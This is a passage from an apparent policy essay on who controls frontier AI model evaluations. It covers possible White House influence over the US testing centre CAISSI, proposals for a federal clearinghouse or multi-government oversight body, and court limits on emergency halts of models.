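All of these designs except perhaps insurance need some government backing, and a government may also want a particular result, such as a pass for a national champion's model or a fail for a company it dislikes. ARI writes that the Trump administration is already regularly preventing releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". Published tests and written reasons would limit the government's influence as well as the developers'.

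The American government's own evaluators have little protection. They work at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly CAISI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report on 12 October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, according to the same report, the commerce secretary had invited the two men to help manage the centre.

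In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from 8 November, two anonymous former officials say that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics feared that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money.

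Neither report shows that anyone changed a finding. The centre also stopped publishing before the move, since Congress was asking about the missing reports in August. But according to the commerce official, the White House had been involved since about April, when the centre's new director lost the job within days. These events could reflect political control or the troubles of a small office without a leader. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the centre no longer publishes its results.

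The Federation of American Scientists hopes Congress can create something more durable. It argues in a memo that federal agencies have become less able to provide neutral technical oversight because of *Trump v. Slaughter* and *Loper Bright*, a 2024 decision that ended courts' deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws. But the proposed clearinghouse would also be federal, and a president who could direct it could influence which evaluator tested which company. Assigning evaluators by lottery from an accredited list would reduce this risk, though the government could still control who was on it.

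Brundage and colleagues would let several governments appoint and remove members of their proposed oversight body, and would give it several sources of funding, so that no single government could dismiss the board or cut off its money. But nearly all of the developers the body would most need to test are American, and the US government could still deny it access to their models.

ARI uses the courts to check the government's emergency power to halt a model. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it, and they would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. This protects a developer from an arbitrary ban, but it does not help the public when the government ignores a bad result, because there is no order to challenge. To address this, the law could require the evaluators to publish each rating by a fixed date and forbid other officials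 from editing it.
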